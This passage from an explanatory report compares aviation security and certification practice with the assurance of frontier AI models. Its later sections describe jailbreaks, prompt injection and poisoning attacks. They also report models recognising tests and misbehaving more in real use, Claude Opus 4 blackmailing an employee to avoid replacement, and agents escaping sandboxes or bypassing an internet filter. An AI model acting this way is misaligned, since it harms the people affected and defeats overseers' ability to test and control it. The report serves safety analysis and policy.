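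The process covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malware, forged data and break-ins to the navigation computers through the cabin wi-fi. It doesn't cover jamming or physical attacks such as cutting a cable.

The FAA has required protection of this kind since the Boeing 787, through special conditions for each project. It issued 68 of them for cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022. *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (FAA, 2024) found the agency's existing rules, including section 25.1309, inadequate for these threats and proposed a permanent rule. By June 2026 the FAA had not sent the final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). EASA put equivalent requirements into its standards in July 2020.

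### The security assessment, step by step

The invented airliner's landing computer steers by satellite navigation, and an independent check compares its position with a radio beam. Suppose mechanics use one laptop to load both the landing computer's runway positions and the check's 20-metre limit. EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020) accepts the two standards as a way to comply and lists the steps of the assessment. On this aircraft they might go like this:

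1. **Describe the security environment.** The team assumes that the airline controls who uses the laptop.
2. **List what needs protecting.** This includes the landing computer, the check and the files that each one reads.
3. **Find the attack paths.** The laptop sometimes connects to the airline's office network, and the office network connects to the internet.
4. **Assess the consequences for safety.** Someone who altered both files could move the runway and stop the check from noticing. In fog, that would be catastrophic.
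5. **Evaluate the threat, given the existing protection.** The laptop has a password, but the aircraft accepts any file in the right format.
6. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** It isn't, so the team makes the aircraft reject files without the manufacturer's digital signature. It tests this protection and repeats the assessment.
7. **Write instructions for service.** The airline needs to know, for example, how to replace a signing key that someone has stolen.

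An attacker with the laptop can defeat both the landing computer and the check, even though the safety engineers reasonably called them independent because they have different designs and sensors. Because a threat can spread between systems, the FAA's proposal would require applicants to consider them together as well as separately.

Torens explains that engineers carry out the security assessment for the whole aircraft and again for each system, first in a preliminary form and then on the finished design. Like the safety assessment, it takes place well above the software level, where DO-178C applies. The software team mostly receives the results as extra requirements.

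The team also has to test the protection. EASA expects a mixture of analysis, robustness testing, inspections and reviews, and, where necessary, tests from an adversary's point of view. DO-178C has no counterpart to these adversarial tests. Its testers try abnormal inputs, but they derive them from the requirements, and an attacker may use inputs that the requirements don't cover.

### Grading a threat without a probability

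A safety engineer can estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody can estimate how often an attack will occur, because that depends on the attacker's intentions and abilities, which may change suddenly. The standards therefore grade attacks by difficulty rather than frequency.

Lomas (2025), in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a*, an article from a security-testing company, describes the scoring. The assessor considers three things:

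- **Preparation:** whether the attacker needs only public information or inside knowledge.
- **Window of opportunity:** whether the attack is possible at any time or only in certain phases of flight.
- **Execution:** how much expertise the attacker needs, and whether ordinary tools are enough.

The resulting protection score runs from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). The assessor has to score every route through the connected systems, because an attacker will take the easiest one. Whether a score is good enough depends on the harm and the type of aircraft. For example, EASA says a threat with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

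Each protective measure also gets a security assurance level, from 0 to 3, which expresses how much confidence people can have in it. Torens gives the minimum levels:

| Worst effect of a successful attack | Security assurance required |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two independent, different and isolated measures, one at level 3 and one at level 2 |
| Hazardous | Level 3 |
| Major | Level 2 |
| Minor | Level 1 |
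| No safety effect | Level 0 |

A security assurance level is separate from the software's design assurance level (A to E). A level A program that correctly loads any file it receives has excellent design assurance but offers no protection against a forged file.

The difficulty of an attack is a reasonable substitute for its probability, but the two can differ a great deal. A government might spend years on a very hard attack, and an easy one might never happen because nobody would gain from it. The FAA's proposal would require applicants to analyse the "likelihood of exploitation", which depends only partly on difficulty.

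### How the results return to the safety assessment

EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a study by outside consultants, describes safety and security as meeting at the level of the aircraft, where threats and hazards both end in a failure condition and differ only in the intention behind them. Security engineers can therefore use the severity grades that safety engineers have already worked out.

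They also have to submit their own work for safety assessment, because a signature check is a new function with its own failure conditions. If it wrongly rejects a genuine file at the gate, the flight leaves late. If it ran again during an approach and wrongly erased the runway positions, the effect could be major, and its software would need level C.

Once an aircraft is in service, authorities can order its owner to fix a security weakness, just as they can for a cracked bracket. In February 2026 the FAA ordered owners of certain Bombardier aircraft to fit locks to network interfaces, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). EASA also expects manufacturers to consider whether someone deliberately caused any fault that an operator reports.

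The standards are still developing. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) replaced ED-202A with ED-202B, mainly to improve how engineers assess the effect of a change. According to Papageorgiou's *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (2026), EASA's guidance recognises ED-202A. Papageorgiou also announces a new document that answers common industry questions about how to apply both standards.

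### Part-IS and the organisations behind the aircraft

The digital signature protects the airliner only if nobody steals the manufacturer's signing key. The key is in an office, where the aircraft's type certificate doesn't apply. Europe's Part-IS rules cover such places, and require aviation organisations to run an information security management system, assess their risks, detect and respond to incidents, and report serious ones to the authority within 72 hours.

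One regulation has applied since October 2025 to companies that design and build aircraft and to airports. A second has applied to most other organisations since February 2026. EASA's overview lists airlines, maintenance companies, flight schools, air traffic control and the authorities themselves among those covered by the rules.

For learned components, this extends protection to training, where their behaviour originates. An attacker could change how the runway finder behaves by altering the labels on its training images, without access to an aircraft.

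### Satellite navigation and the friendly environment

Spoofing means broadcasting false satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position or time. Civil receivers were mostly designed to handle weak or missing signals, not false ones that are strong and consistent.

Since 2023, crews near several conflict zones have regularly encountered such signals. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. The August figure is about 1.5% of the roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day worldwide. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of satellite interference in 2023 and 733 in roughly the first eight months of 2025. The Swedish reports also cover jamming, and some of the increase may come from crews reporting more often.

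The safety arithmetic fails in these areas. Suppose a receiver gives a believable false position once in 100,000 hours. Two receivers with independent faults would both be wrong in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But a false signal reaches both receivers, so the second adds almost no protection, and every other aircraft nearby may be affected too.

The consequences also spread to other aircraft systems. OPSGROUP's members reported wrong clocks and false terrain warnings, sometimes long after the aircraft had left the area. Crews who repeatedly hear false warnings may start to ignore them or switch the warning system off, which removes a protection against flying into terrain. A safety assessment that considers the loss of satellite navigation in isolation would miss these effects.

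The hypothetical airliner would be better protected, because a false satellite position would disagree with the radio beam and lead to a go-around. But the check would fail if someone faked both signals so that they agreed.

The security standards were slow to cover the problem. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2014) excluded navigation services run by national agencies and named GPS as an example. The 2018 edition dropped that exclusion from its scope, and the FAA's 2024 proposal lists GPS data as a possible source of vulnerability. Jamming is still outside the definition, although a crew may encounter both jamming and spoofing on the same flight.

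### Attacks on learned components

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA adds three security objectives for learned components. The applicant should identify the risks that machine learning brings, document how it will deal with them, and verify that the protection works. EASA names three kinds of attack:

- **Evasion:** a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. A few altered details in a scene might move the runway finder's estimate by 50 metres.
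- **Poisoning:** someone alters the data so that the network learns a behaviour the attacker has chosen.
- **Oracle attacks:** someone sends the network carefully chosen inputs and studies its answers. This can reveal enough to prepare an evasion attack or to copy the network.

Poisoning is particularly hard for learning assurance to detect. If an attacker teaches the runway finder to make an error only when a rare marking is present, and no test image contains the marking, the error rate on the test set doesn't change. EASA mentions a technique called STRIP, which mixes other images into an input and measures how much the answers vary. An answer that stays the same whatever the engineer mixes in may depend on a planted marking. The technique works best if the marking has a strong effect, so a clean result doesn't rule out subtler tampering.

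EASA admits that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. It expects a learned component's protection to weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology, and wants designers to make systems that "fail safely and securely" under unforeseen attacks. This favours adding an external monitor with different sensors over trying to make the network itself resist every attack.

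Industry guidance is at an earlier stage. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 leaves security out, and the committee behind it approved a security subgroup only in July 2025. A month later, SAE International and EUROCAE said that the subgroup was still writing its charter and would begin by looking for gaps in existing guidance. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the resulting report as a draft. Until that report is published, an applicant with a learned component has EASA's objectives but no agreed industry method for meeting them.

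### Why an attacker breaks the statistics

The 3/n rule and the generalisation bounds assume that inputs in service resemble a random sample. An attacker chooses the input.

Suppose an airline uses a neural network to inspect photographs of brake parts, and the network wrongly passes one in every million photographs of worn parts. The developer has measured this error rate properly on a very large random sample. Workshops photograph 10,000 worn parts a day, so the network passes a worn part about once every 100 days.

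A dishonest supplier wants to sell worn parts and can vary 20 details of a photograph, such as the lighting and the background. Each detail has two settings, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Suppose all of them are equally common in ordinary photographs and only one fools the network. If the supplier tried them in random order, it would need about half a million photographs on average to find that one.

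But the network also displays a score for how worn the part looks, and each correct setting lowers the score slightly. The supplier changes one detail, keeps the change if the score falls, and moves on to the next. This takes at most 21 photographs, including the first.

The supplier then shares the arrangement with 99 others. If each of the 100 suppliers submits five worn parts a day, the network passes 500 a day, 50,000 times as many as before. The network hasn't changed, and one in a million is still the correct rate for photographs taken honestly.

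The overall failure rate f is:

f = (1 − h) × p + h × s

Here p is the failure rate on ordinary inputs, h is the share of inputs that come from people using the trick, and s is how often the trick works. If p is one in a million and the trick always works, one hostile input in 10,000 makes f about 100 times p. More random tests give a better estimate of p, but they don't measure h or s.

Hiding the score would make the search harder, though not as hard as the figure of half a million photographs suggests. The supplier could train its own network to imitate the airline's and search the imitation for weaknesses, because inputs that fool one network often fool another.

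A mathematical proof, where one is possible, covers every input in its range, including those an attacker chooses. The attacker then has to find an input outside that range or a mistake in how the property was specified.

### When users want the model to fail

Few people can send data to a landing computer, but anyone with an account can send text to a public frontier model. Some users want the model to do things its developer forbids. They can try as often as they like, and a method that works can spread to thousands of people within hours.

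A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested.

The effort experts needed to break safeguards had grown a great deal in some cases. The institute compared two models released six months apart on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed about 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's. This is progress, but seven hours is still less than one working day, and the result applies to one category of request on particular models. Safeguards varied widely between developers.

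In February 2026, researchers at the institute described an automated search for jailbreaks in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. The only feedback it required was whether a classifier had flagged each attempt, and it succeeded against some of the strongest safeguards in use. Because the search set off many flags, a developer that reviews an account's whole history has a good chance of stopping the attacker before the search succeeds, though it may miss the pattern if it examines each request separately.

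In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for a user. A November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes under Yoshua Bengio, reported that skilled attackers using this method still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

If the attempts were independent, that would mean each one succeeds about 7% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 97%. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, while some targets may resist however often the attacker tries.

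Poisoning affects frontier models too. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number was about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones had trained on far more text. Producing nonsense is a mild effect, and the models were much smaller than frontier models, but the result is evidence against the idea that a huge amount of clean data will dilute a small amount of poisoned data.

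### A model that recognises the test

The sample can also be misleading without any attacker, if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test. Ordinary software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Traceability should expose such code in an aircraft program, but it can't expose the equivalent behaviour in a neural network.

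Language models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. In pairs of one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for the human comparison group.

A model's behaviour can vary with whether it classifies a situation as real or as a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that was about to replace it and gave it the means to blackmail an employee. The model blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. This doesn't prove that the classification caused the difference, because something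 else in a run could have influenced both the classification and the blackmail.

A later experiment tested the cause more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated safety tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Developers have since replaced all these models, but the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

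A hypothetical example shows the effect on a measured failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 80% of evaluations and 5% of real tasks as tests.

| | Evaluation | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks in which it suspects a test | 80% | 5% |
| Measured or actual misbehaviour | 0.28% | 0.96% |

The evaluation understates the rate by a factor of more than three. Running a million more evaluations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations, and can examine the model's internals for signs of suspicion. But the 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts only stated suspicion, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

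### Grading resistance by the attacker's effort

If nobody can state a probability of attack, a frontier model's developer could state how hard an attack would be, as aircraft engineers do. The most developed scheme is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluators give each attack points for what it requires. An attack that takes an expert up to a month scores 4 points for the time and 6 for the expertise. It scores more if it also depends on secret information, limited opportunities or special equipment. A product counts as resisting a basic attacker only if its easiest known attack scores at least 10 points, and a highly capable attacker only if that attack scores at least 25.

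The two jailbreaks that took the institute's experts 10 minutes and seven hours can go on the same scale:

| What the attack required | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes: 0 points | 7 hours: 0 points |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 points | Expert: 6 points |
| Information | Public: 0 points | Public: 0 points |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 points | Unlimited: 0 points |
| Equipment | Ordinary: 0 points | Ordinary: 0 points |
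| **Total** | **6** | **6** |

Both fall short of the lowest grade. If the testers had some inside information, that might add 3 points, but both would still fall short. A fortyfold improvement earns no points, because all times up to a day get the same score. A scale for frontier models would need finer steps at the bottom.

Such a scale would have clear advantages over reporting the share of harmful requests a model refused. It would measure the easiest way past the model's safeguards, and customers could compare two developers whose testers had similar skills and worked for a similar time. It would also make it obvious when testing was brief, since a developer that paid for only five hours of testing couldn't claim that its safeguards withstand a month of attacks.

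Even a long evaluation that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't rule out one being found after release. If experts spend 1,000 hours on a model without finding one, then by the 3/n rule, similar people working in similar ways could still find up to three per 1,000 hours. If 10,000 equally skilled people each tried for an hour after release, they could find up to 30, and a single one would be enough to defeat the model's safeguards.

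The grade also describes only the first attack. Once an expert publishes a jailbreak, a beginner can copy it in a minute, and the same model scores zero. Publishing an attack method also removes some of a smart card's protection, but a thief may still need the card and a laboratory, while someone copying a jailbreak often needs only the text. The grade would therefore need a date and a plan for repeating the tests, especially as AI tools take over some of the work that once required an expert.

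Makers of safes face a similar problem and rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. A 30-minute safe is useful if a guard arrives within 20 minutes. For a frontier model that runs on its developer's computers, the equivalent is to measure how quickly the developer notices and blocks a new jailbreak. Seven hours of resistance could be very useful if the developer usually notices an attacker's search within two hours. If the developer has released the weights publicly, attackers can search on their own computers, where the developer can't see them or install a fix.

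## When approval happens, and what follows it

When an AI developer blocks a new jailbreak, it changes the system it tested, usually without needing approval from anyone outside the company. An aircraft manufacturer has much less freedom, because the aviation authority approves one exact configuration and the manufacturer must account for every later difference from it.

### What approval freezes

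For software, the configuration includes the program, its requirements and tests, and the compiler that produced it. Every item has a version number, and the team archives enough to rebuild the identical program many years later. The team needs a written record of the problem and the fix to change anything.

The team also carries out a change impact analysis, following the traceability links from the changed item to everything that depends on it. On the invented airliner, pilots might complain that the landing check aborts good approaches. The team decides to make the program wait for five bad position comparisons in a row instead of three. At 20 comparisons a second, the wait grows from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and the aircraft sinks about another foot before the go-around begins. The team repeats the timing tests and shows the new figure to the safety engineers, but doesn't need to repeat tests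 that don't depend on the wait.

Under American rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on strength, reliability, operation or anything else that matters to airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the FAA must approve them. For minor changes, the manufacturer can use a procedure that the FAA has already accepted.

This works badly for a neural network, because retraining can alter every weight. Say the team adds snowy images to the runway finder's training set, and its misses on the 18,000 test images fall from 36 to 30. The new version may have corrected 24 of the earlier mistakes and made 18 new ones, perhaps all at one airport. No link connects the snowy images to that airport, so the team has to repeat all the tests. It will also need new test images eventually, because it has now used this set to choose between versions.

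A network that never changes can also become less accurate as its surroundings change. If airports replace their runway lights with a different type, the frozen runway finder is still fitted to the old ones. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends drift monitoring, which compares the inputs and outputs in service with those from training. It also finds that practical guidance for this stage is vague or left to developers and operators. Monitoring can show that the network needs retraining, but the retrained version needs its own evidence.

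### Models replaced every few months

Frontier models change much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release its successor in October, but shelved the successor because of internal test results.

At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer that needed a year of experience to support a claim about one model would replace that model about six times in that time. Some of the evidence might apply to the next version, but someone would have to show that it did. Businesses can often keep using a fixed version for a while, which helps, but the developer decides when to withdraw it.

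Freezing a frontier model completely would also be dangerous, because the developer may need to change a classifier the same day someone publishes a jailbreak. One solution is to approve certain kinds of change in advance, along with the tests each must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows this for some devices that use AI. This approach would suit a classifier update better than a new model, whose abilities nobody can list beforehand.

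### From a report to an order

Aviation also has a system for finding faults after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FAA about certain failures within 24 hours of identifying them. Under European rules, pilots, mechanics and others must report safety occurrences within 72 hours, and their organisations then have another 72 hours to inform the authority.

Serious cases go to an investigation agency separate from the regulator, such as the NTSB in the United States or the BEA in France. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The manufacturer helps because it understands the equipment, but it doesn't lead the investigation.

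The agency can only recommend changes, but the authority can order them with an airworthiness directive. Nobody may then fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows.

### The A320 action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

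The NTSB opened an investigation the next day. Its investigators watched Thales examine the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which Thales had made. These computers move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

Airbus suspected a software version called L104. On 28 November 2025, it warned airlines in an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104*, that solar flares could affect computers running this version. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the weakness.

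A program can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation, even though radiation acts on the hardware. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a single energetic particle can flip a bit in memory. If a program stores the number 33 as 00100001, flipping the first bit turns it into 161. Designers usually protect against this with several computers that check one another. Software can also help by keeping three copies of important values and restoring any copy that disagrees with the other two.

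Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other computers did not check and that had too little software protection. He calls this a guess. The NTSB had not published a final cause when he wrote in May 2026, and in July EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

EASA and the FAA both issued emergency directives on 28 November, 29 days after the incident and before its cause was confirmed. EASA required the change before an affected aircraft's next flight after 29 November, though airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

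About 6,000 of the roughly 11,300 aircraft in the A320 family were potentially affected (Airbus, 2025; The National, 2025). Most were repaired by going back to the previous software version, L103+, which took about three hours. Some needed different hardware. By 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify.

Good records made this speed possible. The weakness mattered only in certain combinations of software, wingtips and other features, which Airbus listed by modification number. In the United States, the directive covered 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 were likely to need work, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). A mechanic could confirm the version from a part number. Airlines also had an approved earlier version to install.

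L104 was itself a safety improvement. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (February 2024) listed it among upgrades that keep the aircraft's automatic protections available after other failures. The incident came 20 months later. If 6,000 aircraft had flown with L104 for an average of one year, at 3,000 hours each, the fleet would have had one known event of this kind in 18 million flight hours, which is longer than any test programme before approval could have run.

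Frontier models can accumulate experience much faster. At a billion uses a day, a model reaches 18 million in under half an hour. But a subtly wrong answer is harder to notice than an aircraft diving, and the person who receives it may never know it was wrong.

### The 737 MAX, grounded for 20 months

The same system worked much less well for the 737 MAX. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to add flight manual instructions for responding when a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its nose down. Boeing started work on new software, and airlines kept flying the aircraft.

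This first correction still relied on pilots to respond well, the same assumption that had led Boeing to misclassify MCAS. An FAA analysis from the time, which Congress released a year later, estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed the design. The second crash came four months after the directive.

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March after new data showed similarities between the two flights.

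Airlines could not simply go back to an earlier version, because Boeing had designed the MAX to fly with MCAS. The new software compares both sensors, activates once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't counter it with the control column. Boeing also had to separate some wiring, and airlines had to give their pilots simulator training.

The review found another problem. According to the Seattle Times, tests in 2019 simulated flipped bits in a flight-control computer, a fault much like the suspected cause of the A320 incident. In one case a test pilot failed to recover in time, so Boeing changed the software so that the two flight-control computers check each other. The FAA allowed flights again on 18 November 2020, and EASA did so in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

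Developers of frontier models can copy the A320 repair only if they still have a safe earlier version. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch every user back to the previous model within hours, but that model may have the same fault. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### How far the record depends on corrections

The numerical targets behind aviation's levels come partly from historical accident rates. EASA's guidance on section 25.1309 derives its target of one in a billion per flight hour from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours due to operational and airframe-related causes. Aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, and the guidance divides that share among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

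The objectives at each level rest on expert judgement and on the good safety record of the aircraft that met them. But finding and fixing faults after approval also contributed to that record.

A hypothetical fleet shows how much difference this can make. Its 1,000 aircraft fly a total of 90 million hours over 30 years, and their design contains four hidden faults. Each fault causes trouble once every 2 million hours on average, and one in ten of these events is a crash.

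| When the manufacturer fixes each fault | Expected crashes in 30 years |
|---|---|
| Never | 18 |
| After the first crash it causes | About 4 |
| After the first trouble of any kind | 0.4 |

Every row has the same design assurance, yet the number of crashes differs by a factor of 45. The figures are based on an immediate and perfect fix, so they overstate what corrections achieve. The effect was smaller in the real case of the MAX, which had two such crashes, while the FAA's analysis had projected about 15 more without a fix.

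This is the basis of a serious argument against applying the levels to frontier AI. The aviation industry could learn how well level A worked because it could lose an aircraft, investigate and improve the rest. Even the best row of the table leaves a 34% chance of at least one crash, which an airline industry can survive. If a single failure could cause a permanent catastrophe, that chance would be intolerable, because no later correction would help. The same development evidence would therefore provide much less assurance in that case.

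### What can be learned without a disaster

Defenders of the aviation model can reply that authorities demand evidence without waiting for a crash. A new type must complete analysis, ground tests and flight tests before it carries passengers. The Airbus A380 was a new design and the largest airliner ever built, yet it had no fatal accidents in its first 15 years of airline service.

They can also point out that many corrections follow nonfatal incidents. The A320 action is a good example, and Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes another. Most reported losses of the automatic flight system followed a failure or restart of the computer that manages the route. Airbus changed the design so that the autopilot stays on in a simpler mode when that computer fails.

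The reply is right about faults that cause mild trouble before they cause disaster, but people still have to recognise the warning. The crew who landed the Lion Air aircraft safely the day before its crash reported some of the faults, but didn't mention the stick shaker or that they had switched off the electric trim, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

Some dangers from frontier models should also give mild warnings. If an agent escapes from a weak sandbox and does little damage, its developer gets a warning before a more capable agent escapes from a stronger sandbox. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first clear sign could be the attack. A model that behaves well whenever its inputs look like a test might also give no useful warning. For those dangers, the evidence has to come before approval, and the aviation record offers little guidance on how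 much would be enough.

### Incidents before release

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached external computer systems during training or testing. Some models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In a later case, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access.

Several pauses followed. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models whenever they had access to tools. It planned to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

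The companies chose to make these pauses themselves. A directive from EASA applies to every airline in its territory that flies the aircraft, and the FAA adopted the A320 order for American airlines on the same day. When one AI developer pauses, a rival with the same weakness in its sandbox can continue. Outside researchers published reports on the largest incident, but they depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas the NTSB can legally demand evidence.

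A certificate for public release would not have covered these incidents, because they happened during the companies' own training and testing. If approval is supposed to protect outsiders, some form of it must come earlier.

Requiring full approval before testing would be circular, because developers need the tests to produce the evidence for approval. Aviation regulators solve the same problem for prototypes by issuing limited permits.

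### Permits for experimental flight

An American company that wants to fly a prototype applies for an experimental certificate. It tells the FAA the purpose of the flights, roughly how many it needs and where they will take place. It must not carry paying passengers, and test flights must stay over open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic. In Europe, the equivalent is a permit to fly, which is for aircraft that have not been shown to meet the airworthiness standards but can fly safely under defined conditions.

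These limits mostly protect people who did not agree to take part. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on its first test flight, after someone accidentally erased data that three of its engines needed. Four of the six crew died, but nobody on the ground did.

A similar permit for a frontier model could specify which tools and networks it may use, who may give it tasks, and what would stop the run. The developer would have to show that the sandbox can contain the model, but not that the model is safe for the public. OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training address some of the same issues, but the company's own leaders would approve them.

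The permit need not be equally strict at every stage. While a model is only learning to predict text, it has no tools and takes no actions, so the main concern is theft of the weights. The risk to outsiders rises when the developer lets the model run programs or use a network, as in much reinforcement learning and in cybersecurity tests, so that is the natural point to require a permit.

The comparison is weakest on containment. A prototype has a known range, so an authority can draw its test area on a map, but a model that escapes its sandbox can reach a computer on another continent in less than a second. Aircraft designers also calculate how a prototype should fly before its first flight, and test pilots then increase its speed and altitude in small steps. Developers can increase a model's access gradually too, but they are less able to predict what it will do with each new tool. An authority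 would have to test the sandbox against a model more capable than the developer expects, and it could require that the most dangerous tests run on computers with no outside connection.
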